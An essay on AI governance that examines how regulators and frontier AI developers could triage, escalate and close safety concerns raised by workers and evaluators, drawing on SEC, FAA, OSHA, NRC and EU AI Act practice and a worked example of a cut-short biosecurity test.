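Any authority that invites reports must triage them by seriousness and credibility to decide how to respond to each one. This can be a large job. In fiscal year 2024, the SEC received about 24,980 whistleblower tips, or roughly 100 every working day, and counted 45,130 tips, complaints and referrals in total.

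The SEC's whistleblower total for 2024 looked like a record. Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, compared it with 18,354 tips in 2023 and 12,322 in 2022, but noted that two people had sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. Everyone else sent fewer than 11,000. According to the SEC, the same two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025. The total therefore rose by about 8% from 2024 to 2025, while tips from everyone else rose by more than a third. A regulator that measured public concern by the raw count would have misjudged it in both years.

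In fiscal year 2024 the SEC gave awards totalling more than $255 million to 47 people. The number of awards is a poor measure of how many of that year's 24,980 tips were useful, because awards follow only large, finished cases. Many of the winners had probably sent their tips years earlier, and a useful tip can also lead to a smaller sanction or none. Of the 47 people, 27 prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination, and the other 20 contributed significantly to one already under way. At least some tips are valuable enough that losing them would be a serious failure.

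A regulator can give a complaint plenty of attention after triage and still do almost no independent checking. This happened in the SEC's best-known failure, when it did not uncover Bernard Madoff's fraud. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations. Staff caught Madoff in contradictions but accepted his explanations without checking them against outside records.

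If Koch's guess of dozens of serious cases worldwide is about right, an AI authority would probably get far fewer tips from insiders. But public portals also attract angry users, people convinced that a chatbot is conscious, and perhaps a few senders as prolific as the SEC's two. Such senders could now use a language model to write their complaints. Officials would mainly have to find the handful of insiders among all these people. Beri and Baker recommend enough staff and money for this "tip-sifting", partly because handling tips well encourages future whistleblowers to come forward.

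A regulator could sensibly start by sorting reports according to how bad the harm could be, how soon it could happen, whether the sender was in a position to know, and what could be checked quickly. A report's polish and confidence are poor guides to how seriously to take it, since a worried evaluator may write only two vague sentences for fear of identifying herself.

### What AI authorities can do today

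The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, nearly a full pyramid of responses for general-purpose models. The Commission can begin with a "structured dialogue" and then demand information. If the answers aren't enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. American state authorities have far fewer options between asking a question and filing a lawsuit.

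| Response | EU AI Office | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compulsory request for information | Yes, with fines for false or missing answers | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, by subpoena |
| Evaluation of the model | Yes | No specific power | No specific power |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Yes | Only through a court | Only through a court |
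| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, through a court | From 2027, up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones, through a court |

The Commission does not appear to have made public any evaluation, restriction or fine under its powers, though it may have questioned companies in private. Before those powers began in August 2026, it relied on persuasion. It said that during the first year of its code of practice, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet met every commitment as acting in good faith. California's attorney general has already sued OpenAI, in November 2026.

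Regulators have used the stronger measures against an AI company under privacy law. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, changed its privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service about four weeks later. In December 2024 the authority fined it €15 million, which OpenAI contested. The restriction seems to have produced changes quickly, but improving privacy notices is far easier than making a model unable to help someone build a weapon.

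SB 53's fine looks small beside the $50 million delay in the earlier example. Several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity and forces a company to hand over documents. But the fine alone is a weak deterrent for a company racing to release. The European fine is large enough, but the Commission has yet to impose one.

Two bills in Congress, neither of which has become law, would add options. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency. An AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days.

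### A weak signal of a catastrophe

The pyramid works least well when a failed attempt at persuasion could be fatal. Bommasani and colleagues warned that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and potentially irreversible harm, though experts disagree about how likely that is. A regulator that starts with a letter and waits to see whether it works may not have another chance to prevent the harm.

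Suppose an unsigned message claims that a model due for release in three days helped with a dangerous pathogen in one test run. Officials estimate a 1% chance that the flaw is real and would cause $10 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million. Suspending the release for two weeks would cost the company $50 million and give it time to repair any flaw. A three-day evaluation would cost $10 million in delay. It would find 90% of real flaws and wrongly flag 5% of safe models, and the regulator would order the two-week suspension only if the evaluation flagged the model.

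| Response | Expected harm avoided | Expected cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter that the company answers after the release | $0 | Almost nothing | About $0 |
| Immediate two-week suspension | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Three-day evaluation, then suspension if needed | $90 million | About $13 million | About $77 million |

The evaluation is the better choice here, even though the report is anonymous and almost certainly wrong. If the possible harm were above about $37 billion, missing one real flaw in ten would cost more than the evaluation saves, and immediate suspension would be better. On these assumptions, a weak signal justifies treating the company mildly, but it doesn't justify checking the report slowly or superficially.

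If every message containing the word "pathogen" stopped a release for three days, a rival or a crank could halt releases across the industry. Comparing the expected harm with the cost of delay partly solves this problem. If officials put the probability at one in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the expected harm falls to $1 million, and a $10 million delay isn't worth it. They would still have to tell a 1% message from a 0.01% one, and they can't do that with a formula. The cheapest way to try is to talk to the sender the same day and ask what she saw, how she knows and who else could confirm it. OSHA's manual lists such questions for callers, but its staff apparently spoke to only half the complainants in the audit.

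In most places, regulators also lack the powers to act on the answer. No American state authority can order a three-day evaluation, though the proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a release in an emergency. The Commission can evaluate a model, but the AI Act requires it to consult a board of member states' representatives first, and the whole process is very unlikely to take only three days. An authority that can't test a model quickly has to either ask the developer to cooperate voluntarily or try to stop the release on little evidence, and it will usually choose the first.

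### When the regulator is too close to the company

Cooperation requires trust, which can turn into deference. Inspectors who spend years solving problems with the same company may come to see its difficulties as their own, and some may hope to work there. Responding lightly then becomes a habit, which is hard for outsiders to detect because a phone call leaves much the same public record whether it fixed a problem or concealed it.

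The Transportation Department's inspector general found something similar in aviation. According to GAO, the FAA let Southwest Airlines operate for nearly two years although many of its aircraft didn't comply with weight and balance rules. The case shows that an agency can know about a safety violation and let it continue. It doesn't show that the 2015 policy caused the failure, since regulators who rely on fines can be captured too.

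To guard against this danger, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a third party, such as a union or public interest group, access to the same information as the regulator and the power to challenge a cosy settlement. OSHA does a little of this when it lets a worker see and dispute her employer's reply. A worker at an AI company could be an even better check, because she may be the only person outside management who can tell that a technical answer is evasive. An authority could send her the company's answer through the secure inbox she used to report.

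Giving an advocacy group the same access would be harder, since the answer might reveal a model's design. The AI Act provides a partial substitute, a scientific panel of independent experts that can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. The office doesn't have to act on an alert, but ignoring one would be awkward.

Staffing rules also help. NASA's system employs retired controllers, mechanics and pilots, who know the work, but bars its analysts and managers from keeping a job with the FAA or an airline. An AI regulator would struggle to find enough experts with no past ties to the labs, but it could at least bar anyone with a recent or prospective job at a company from deciding whether to escalate a case against that company.

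### Small reports that add up

A regulator that responds to each report separately can respond too weakly to several reports about the same lab. Suppose officials think there is a 2% chance that a lab's testing programme has broken down. Five employees then report minor lapses, such as a late test or a missing log, and each report is twice as likely to arrive if the programme has broken down. The odds start at 1 to 49 and double five times, to 32 to 49, so the probability rises to about 40%. If five officials each read one report, each would put the probability at about 4% and respond with only a letter.

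The calculation holds only if the reports are independent. Five people who sat in the same meeting have seen roughly the same evidence, and the 14,000 tips that two people sent the SEC show that a high count can mean little. Anonymous portals make independence harder to judge, because officials may not know whether five messages came from five workers or one. They can ask through the portal's inbox, but a dishonest sender will lie.

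The FAA also had trouble handling patterns of violations. In December 2019 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency hadn't given its inspectors enough guidance and training to ensure that Allegiant Air fixed its violations. He recommended clearer instructions on how recurring violations should affect the choice between a compliance action and enforcement. Without those instructions, an inspector could ignore an airline's earlier violations when deciding how to respond to a new one.

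Reports about AI may also be scattered across jurisdictions. If three workers write to regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany respectively, each office sees only one small problem. At OSHA, if several regions receive the same complaint, the national office takes over and deals with the employer. No body has that role for frontier AI, but the authorities could agree to tell one another which company and which type of problem a report concerns, without sharing anything about the sender.

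### Automatic triggers

One reply to all these problems is to take part of the decision away from the official who handles the case. OSHA's criteria and the FAA's exclusions already do this. The AI Incident Reporting Act would add a version for company reports, since the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. An AI authority could adopt triggers such as these:

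- If a credible report concerns a release that will happen before the company's normal deadline to answer, an official contacts the sender and the company the same day.
- If the alleged harm includes mass casualties, a senior official reviews the report within a day, even if the evidence is weak.
- If the company doesn't answer, or evidence contradicts its answer, the authority issues a compulsory request for documents.
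- If a third apparently independent report about the same kind of failure arrives within a year, the authority examines the whole programme instead of the latest lapse.

Triggers have drawbacks. Workers will learn which words produce a fast response, and some will exaggerate to get one. A company might split a problem into pieces that are each too small to set off a trigger. Officials may also treat anything that doesn't set off a trigger as safe, even though nobody has a complete list of AI's dangers.

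Most of this is tolerable if a trigger requires the authority to investigate more closely but never to impose a penalty. After an exaggerated report, a company would then lose some time and have to hand over a few documents. Penalties should still depend on what the authority finds and how the company behaved, so the authority could treat a lab that made an honest mistake and fixed it the way the FAA treats a cooperative pilot.

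Officials who ignore a trigger, as OSHA's inspectors may have done in those 11 cases, should have to write down why, and someone outside the team should read their reasons. The Labor Department's inspector general similarly urged OSHA to interview every complainant or record why it hadn't.

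## Rules for moving a concern up, skipping a tier or closing it

Many concerns never reach a regulator because nobody has settled how long a worker should wait for an answer or who can close the matter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, has detailed rules on both for disputes among its own staff. These rules are a useful model for AI because they cover expert disagreement as well as misconduct. An engineer who thinks a safety analysis is wrong may have no violation to report, and the same is true of many AI researchers with safety concerns.

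### How NRC staff can dissent

An NRC engineer who disagrees with a safety decision normally talks to her supervisor first. Under the NRC's *Open Door Policy* (2015), she can also take the problem to any other manager. These talks have no time limit, and nobody has to keep a record of them.

If talking fails and the disputed document is still awaiting approval, the engineer can file a "non-concurrence". The directive *NRC Non-Concurrence Process* (NRC, 2020) opens this route mainly to people who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document, or whose approval it needs. A manager senior to the one who will sign the document oversees the case. The process has no fixed time limit, but the agency must normally complete it before issuing the document, even if that causes a delay. Supervisors may not hold the engineer responsible for the delay. However, the 2020 revision added a procedure for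 signing a document while a case is still open.

Once the agency has adopted a position, she can instead file a "differing professional opinion". Under *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (NRC, 2023), this had five stages, with time goals in business days:

1. A programme manager checks within 10 days that the opinion concerns the agency's mission and doesn't repeat an old dispute without significant new information.
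2. The programme manager may spend 10 more days trying to settle the matter informally. The case closes at this stage only if the engineer agrees and withdraws it.
3. Within another 10 days, the agency appoints a panel, normally of three people, including one from any list of names she proposes. Where possible, it excludes anyone who helped to form the disputed position.
4. The panel agrees a summary of the concern with her, investigates and reports within 75 days. Her motives and qualifications should play no part.
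5. A senior manager decides within 30 days and explains the decision in writing.

The stages add up to 135 business days, or 27 weeks. She then has 15 business days to appeal, usually to the agency's executive director for operations, who aims to decide within 77. A dispute that used all this time would last about 45 weeks.

A weakness of this design is that the person who decides the dispute normally heads the office that produced the disputed document and doesn't have to follow the panel's advice. On appeal, someone else decides, but contractors can't appeal.

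If an opinion appears to have immediate significance for public health or safety, the programme manager alerts senior managers and the commissioners, who can act without waiting for a panel. The engineer can skip the informal talk if circumstances prevent it. Using the process doesn't affect her right to take a safety concern to the inspector general or Congress.

### Faster cases, but fearful staff

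In March 2026 the agency shortened the process. Mike King, its executive director for operations, said that staff used the two formal routes about ten times a year or less, that cases had been slow, and that many were not very significant for safety (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). The agency now aims to finish a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 business days, down from 59, and a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21. A new screening tool ranks cases by safety significance, and staff assigned to a case work on nothing else until they finish.

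Freeing staff from other work is a clear improvement, because their other duties used to delay cases. But a panel that once had 75 days to report is unlikely to manage the same work within a 21-day process, and Nuclear News doesn't report whether the panel and the appeal remain. Two non-concurrence pilots averaged 7.5 business days, but two pilots are too few to show that reviews are still thorough. The screening tool also relies on an early estimate of safety significance, which may be what the engineer and her managers disagree about.

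The available evidence suggests that fear deters staff more than delay does. A 2016 survey summary by the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that employees worried that using either formal route could have negative consequences for them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* reports that only 15% of staff were willing to raise a safety concern as a differing professional opinion, and 53% thought their co-workers wouldn't use non-concurrence. The organisation is an advocacy group critical of the agency, but these figures come from staff surveys. *NRC and Safety Culture* also quotes a focus group participant who said "the unwritten policy … is you will not — not concur".

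People who used the system also rated it badly. According to *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018), the agency circulated Renee Pedersen's internal study of reprisals in January 2018; she had managed both formal programmes for years. Utility Dive reported that in a 2016 survey included in the study, every response from people who had filed a differing professional opinion described being excluded from work activities and passed over for advancement. There are so few cases a year that this may be only a handful of responses, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The agency says it took the study into account in its 2023 rules. All these ratings are older than those rules, so they can't show what staff think of the present system.

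### A route for outside evaluators

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes similar tiers for independent evaluators who work inside an AI company with roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators would give their findings to a named senior employee responsible for safety, who would be accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety or a possible violation of the law, the evaluators would send a largely unredacted report to a government body.

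Each recipient can make up for a weakness in the one before. A safety executive may play down a finding or lack the power to delay a launch. A board can overrule the executive, but it may side with management. If it does, a government body may have legal powers to intervene. The agreement between the company and the evaluators would specify in advance when the evaluators could go to the government, which body would receive the report and what they would have to redact.

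Charnock and colleagues doubt that companies will agree to let evaluators escalate concerns to government while assessments remain voluntary, since a company that fears being reported may refuse to host them. Their recommended starting point therefore stops at the oversight body, and they list government escalation as a later extension. A law requiring assessments would remove the company's power to refuse. Until one exists, individual evaluators may have to rely on whistleblower protection, so Charnock and colleagues ask companies to preserve those rights in the agreement, with exceptions to confidentiality.

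The first such assessment, by METR at Anthropic in March 2026, appears to have had no formal escalation procedure. Anthropic fixed one gap in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it, so the lack of a procedure did no obvious harm in that case. It would matter more at a company that disagreed with a finding. Evaluators who leave after a visit of set length may not learn until their next visit that the company never fixed a problem. A rule about "unresolved" concerns therefore works best if someone stays to check whether problems get fixed.

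### When a concern should move up

Charnock and colleagues deliberately leave open which criteria should trigger escalation. Severity is an obvious one, but a worker can't easily apply it when she is unsure how serious a problem is. She may find it easier to name the worst plausible outcome and say whether anyone could undo it. After release, a company can still restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights anyone can download. A concern about releasing downloadable weights should therefore move up on weaker evidence.

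A missed deadline is the easiest trigger to apply, because the worker doesn't have to accuse anyone. Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, companies, like authorities, have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, but only authorities can extend the feedback period to six months. These periods may suit an investigation of past fraud. For a decision not yet carried out, the deadline should be the last date on which an answer could still change it, if that comes sooner.

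An inadequate answer is harder to define, because people may call an answer inadequate simply because they disagree with it. A workable test is whether the answer names who made the decision, describes the evidence that person saw and responds to the specific problem. The NRC's 2023 rules require a written decision detailed enough for an independent reader to understand its basis. The Directive requires less, because it defines feedback as information on the action the recipient has taken or plans to take, and the reasons for it. A worker could therefore wait three months and receive only a plan.

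If the person who would normally handle a concern has a conflict of interest, the concern should go to someone else before anyone answers it. For example, if the head of safety approved a shortened test, a complaint about the test should go to someone who doesn't report to him. The worker who complains shouldn't have to prove that the head of safety would be unfair, because his part in the decision is enough reason to redirect the complaint.

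A worker can also use these triggers to decide when to skip a tier. She shouldn't have to wait for a recipient who can't answer in time or who made the disputed decision. The rule should protect her even if she is wrong about either, as long as her belief was reasonable.

### Who may close a case

The Directive lets member states allow an authority to close a case without further action if it assesses the matter and finds the breach clearly minor. The authority must tell the worker and give its reasons. Member states can also allow it to close repeated reports that contain no meaningful new information. An authority that receives thousands of complaints needs rules like these to save staff time.

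With AI, officials risk judging a breach by its size instead of by what it may conceal. A company that runs a test for two days instead of five has committed a small breach of its own procedure, but if the test was meant to show whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, the missing three days could matter a great deal. An authority should therefore ask what the test was meant to detect before calling such a case minor.

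At the NRC, the engineer could end the formal process by withdrawing her opinion at any time before the decision. Managers could still pursue the problem, which is sensible because withdrawing an opinion doesn't remove the hazard. But the 2023 rules also kept withdrawn cases off the agency's internal website, so colleagues couldn't see how often people withdrew. An AI company could publish the number of withdrawals and have someone outside the management chain ask each person why they withdrew.

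If the NRC decided in the engineer's favour, it still had to set completion dates for any follow-up work, keep her informed of progress and explain delays. An AI company should likewise keep a case open until someone has verified the fix. Otherwise it could close the case by promising to repair a safeguard, then release the model without repairing it.

### Keeping the worker's name out of a handover

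A concern can expose the worker who raised it each time it is passed on, even at the informal stage. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes NRC focus groups in which employees recounted meeting with a higher manager about a problem with their supervisor. In every case they recounted, the supervisor learned of the meeting and promptly confronted them.

The NRC lets an engineer file a formal opinion through a "surrogate submitter". She gives the unsigned opinion to a manager or the programme manager, who files it and relays questions and answers between her and the panel. The panel can investigate without knowing her name, and she can still correct its misunderstandings. But the surrogate knows who she is, and freedom of information law may limit what the agency can keep secret. The agency handles fully anonymous submissions through other channels.

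Under the Directive, an authority that lacks the power to deal with a report must send it securely to an authority that can, and must tell the worker that it has done so. It can't reveal her identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without her explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case. Even then, it must normally warn her first.

An AI company or authority could combine these safeguards. The first recipient would write a new summary for the next one instead of forwarding the worker's message, and the worker would check it for details that identify her. Her secure inbox would stay open after the transfer so that the new recipient could question her directly. Writing and checking a summary takes longer than forwarding an email, and a summary can lose an important technical detail, so in an emergency the worker might reasonably choose to send the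 original.

### A test stopped ten days before launch

Suppose Lena evaluates models at the Paris office of a frontier AI developer. On Monday 1 March 2027, she learns that her team spent only two of the planned five days testing whether a new model can help a novice make a pathogen. The team had found nothing alarming when it stopped. The company will release the model on Thursday 11 March.

Finishing the test would take three working days, so somebody must order it by Friday 5 March for the team to run it from Monday 8 to Wednesday 10 March. Lena therefore has four days, rather than ten, to get a useful answer. The table shows how late each recipient could answer if they took the full time, even with Lena contacting all of them in the first week.

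| Route | Date sent | Latest answer | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written consultation, at the three-week pace of AIWI's example | 1 March | About 22 March | 11 |
| Internal report, with OpenAI's 30-day limit for a misconduct update | 2 March | 1 April | 21 |
| Internal report, with the Directive's limits | 2 March | 9 June | 90 |
| Report to an authority, with the Directive's normal limits | 4 March | About 11 June | 92 |

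If she used each tier in turn and every answer took as long as the Directive allows, she would hear from the authority in early October, almost seven months after the launch. Even an acknowledgement of the report she sent on 4 March could arrive as late as launch day. Recipients can answer sooner, but no rule in the table requires it.

The three-month feedback period is useless for the decision she wants to influence. By June, the public would have been using the model for three months, and any safeguard the company added then couldn't undo help the model had already given.

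Now suppose the company and the authority have both adopted a bypass rule. A worker may go to the next recipient if the present one can't answer before the last useful date, took part in the disputed decision or gave an inadequate answer. She must name the decision, the date and the missing step. The new recipient must reply within one working day. Lena's week could then go as follows:

- **Monday 1 March:** She phones a lawyer instead of waiting three weeks for a written consultation. Her team leader tells her that the head of safety approved the shorter test to protect the launch date.
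- **Tuesday 2 March:** Because the head of safety made the decision, she reports to the board's safety committee and attaches the test plan and logs.
- **Wednesday 3 March:** The committee replies that the appropriate people reviewed the test. It doesn't explain why two days were enough.
- **Thursday 4 March:** She reports to the EU's AI Office and gives 5 March as the last useful date. An official contacts her the same day.
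- **Friday 5 March:** The official asks the company why it stopped the test. The company agrees to finish it.
- **Wednesday 10 March:** The team completes the test.

If the result is reassuring, the company launches on time and has paid only for three days of testing. If it is alarming, the company and the AI Office know before the public can use the model.

This outcome depends on the official responding promptly and the company cooperating. If the company refused on Friday, the AI Office almost certainly couldn't complete a formal evaluation before the launch. Lena could consider going to the press, but two days of unremarkable results would be weak grounds for claiming an imminent danger. Under the bypass rule, the question reaches someone with authority while the answer still matters, but that person can still decide not to act.

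A hold like the NRC's non-concurrence would help Lena more. Suppose the release document needs her team's approval, and her objection delays it until a senior manager answers in writing. Even if the answer took 11 business days, until 16 March, the launch would wait. Companies would object that one employee could delay any release. They could reduce the problem by limiting the hold to three working days, allowing only people who worked on the test to place one, and letting a manager who had no part in the decision overrule the objection with written reasons.

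Embedded evaluators could also help if the company hosted them continuously. Lena could show them the logs on Monday without sending secrets outside the company, and they could judge whether two days of testing were enough. But if their agreement let them escalate only as far as the board's safety committee, their formal route would end with the body that gave her the poor answer. A quarterly public report might come weeks after the launch.

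Frontier developers release models so often that a worker can nearly always point to an approaching launch, which makes the bypass rule easy to overuse. Requiring the worker to name the missing step helps, because the recipient can quickly check whether a planned test happened. A general concern about the next model wouldn't qualify for the bypass and would follow the ordinary timetable.

### What to measure

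A company can first measure whether these rules work by how long it takes to answer concerns, but an average or median can hide the worst delay. If it answers nine minor concerns in two days each and one about a release in 90 days, the median is two days. The company can also improve the figure by closing cases without investigating them. A better measure is the share of concerns answered by the last date an answer would be useful, provided that someone records this date when the concern arrives so that staff can't choose a convenient one afterwards.

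The share of concerns that workers escalate can have more than one explanation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2020) surveyed about 2,800 employees, so ten formal cases a year would be roughly one for every 280 people. That rate could mean that informal talks settle nearly everything, as the agency hopes, or that staff are afraid to go further, as the older surveys suggest. A sudden rise could mean that managers have stopped listening or that workers have begun to trust the formal routes. Anonymously surveying people about why they stopped pursuing a concern would help distinguish these explanations.

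The share of concerns that later prove serious depends on which ones anyone checks. Suppose workers raise 100 concerns, the company investigates 20, and 10 prove serious. The company could report that half of the investigated concerns were serious, but that figure leaves out the 80 it closed without investigating. If an outside reviewer checked a random 20 of those and found one serious case, the best estimate would be four among the 80, which means the company missed about four of 14 serious concerns. A sample of 20 is too small for a precise estimate, but it would show that the company was closing some serious cases. The measure can also make prevention look like a false alarm, because if Lena's company repairs a safeguard before anyone tests it properly, nobody may ever learn how dangerous the model was.

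Retaliation is the hardest to measure. The NRC's 2023 rules provide for counting reprisal allegations, investigations opened and investigations that substantiate the allegation. All three counts will be low if people are too afraid to complain. Counting proven cases will also miss much of the harm, because it's hard to prove why a manager left someone out of a meeting or promoted a colleague instead. A company could compare the pay, promotions and departures of people who raised concerns with those of similar colleagues one and two years later. With only ten cases a year, chance could produce a large difference, and publishing the results could reveal who had reported. An independent body could combine the figures from several companies, but the total might then hide the fact that one company treats people who report concerns badly.
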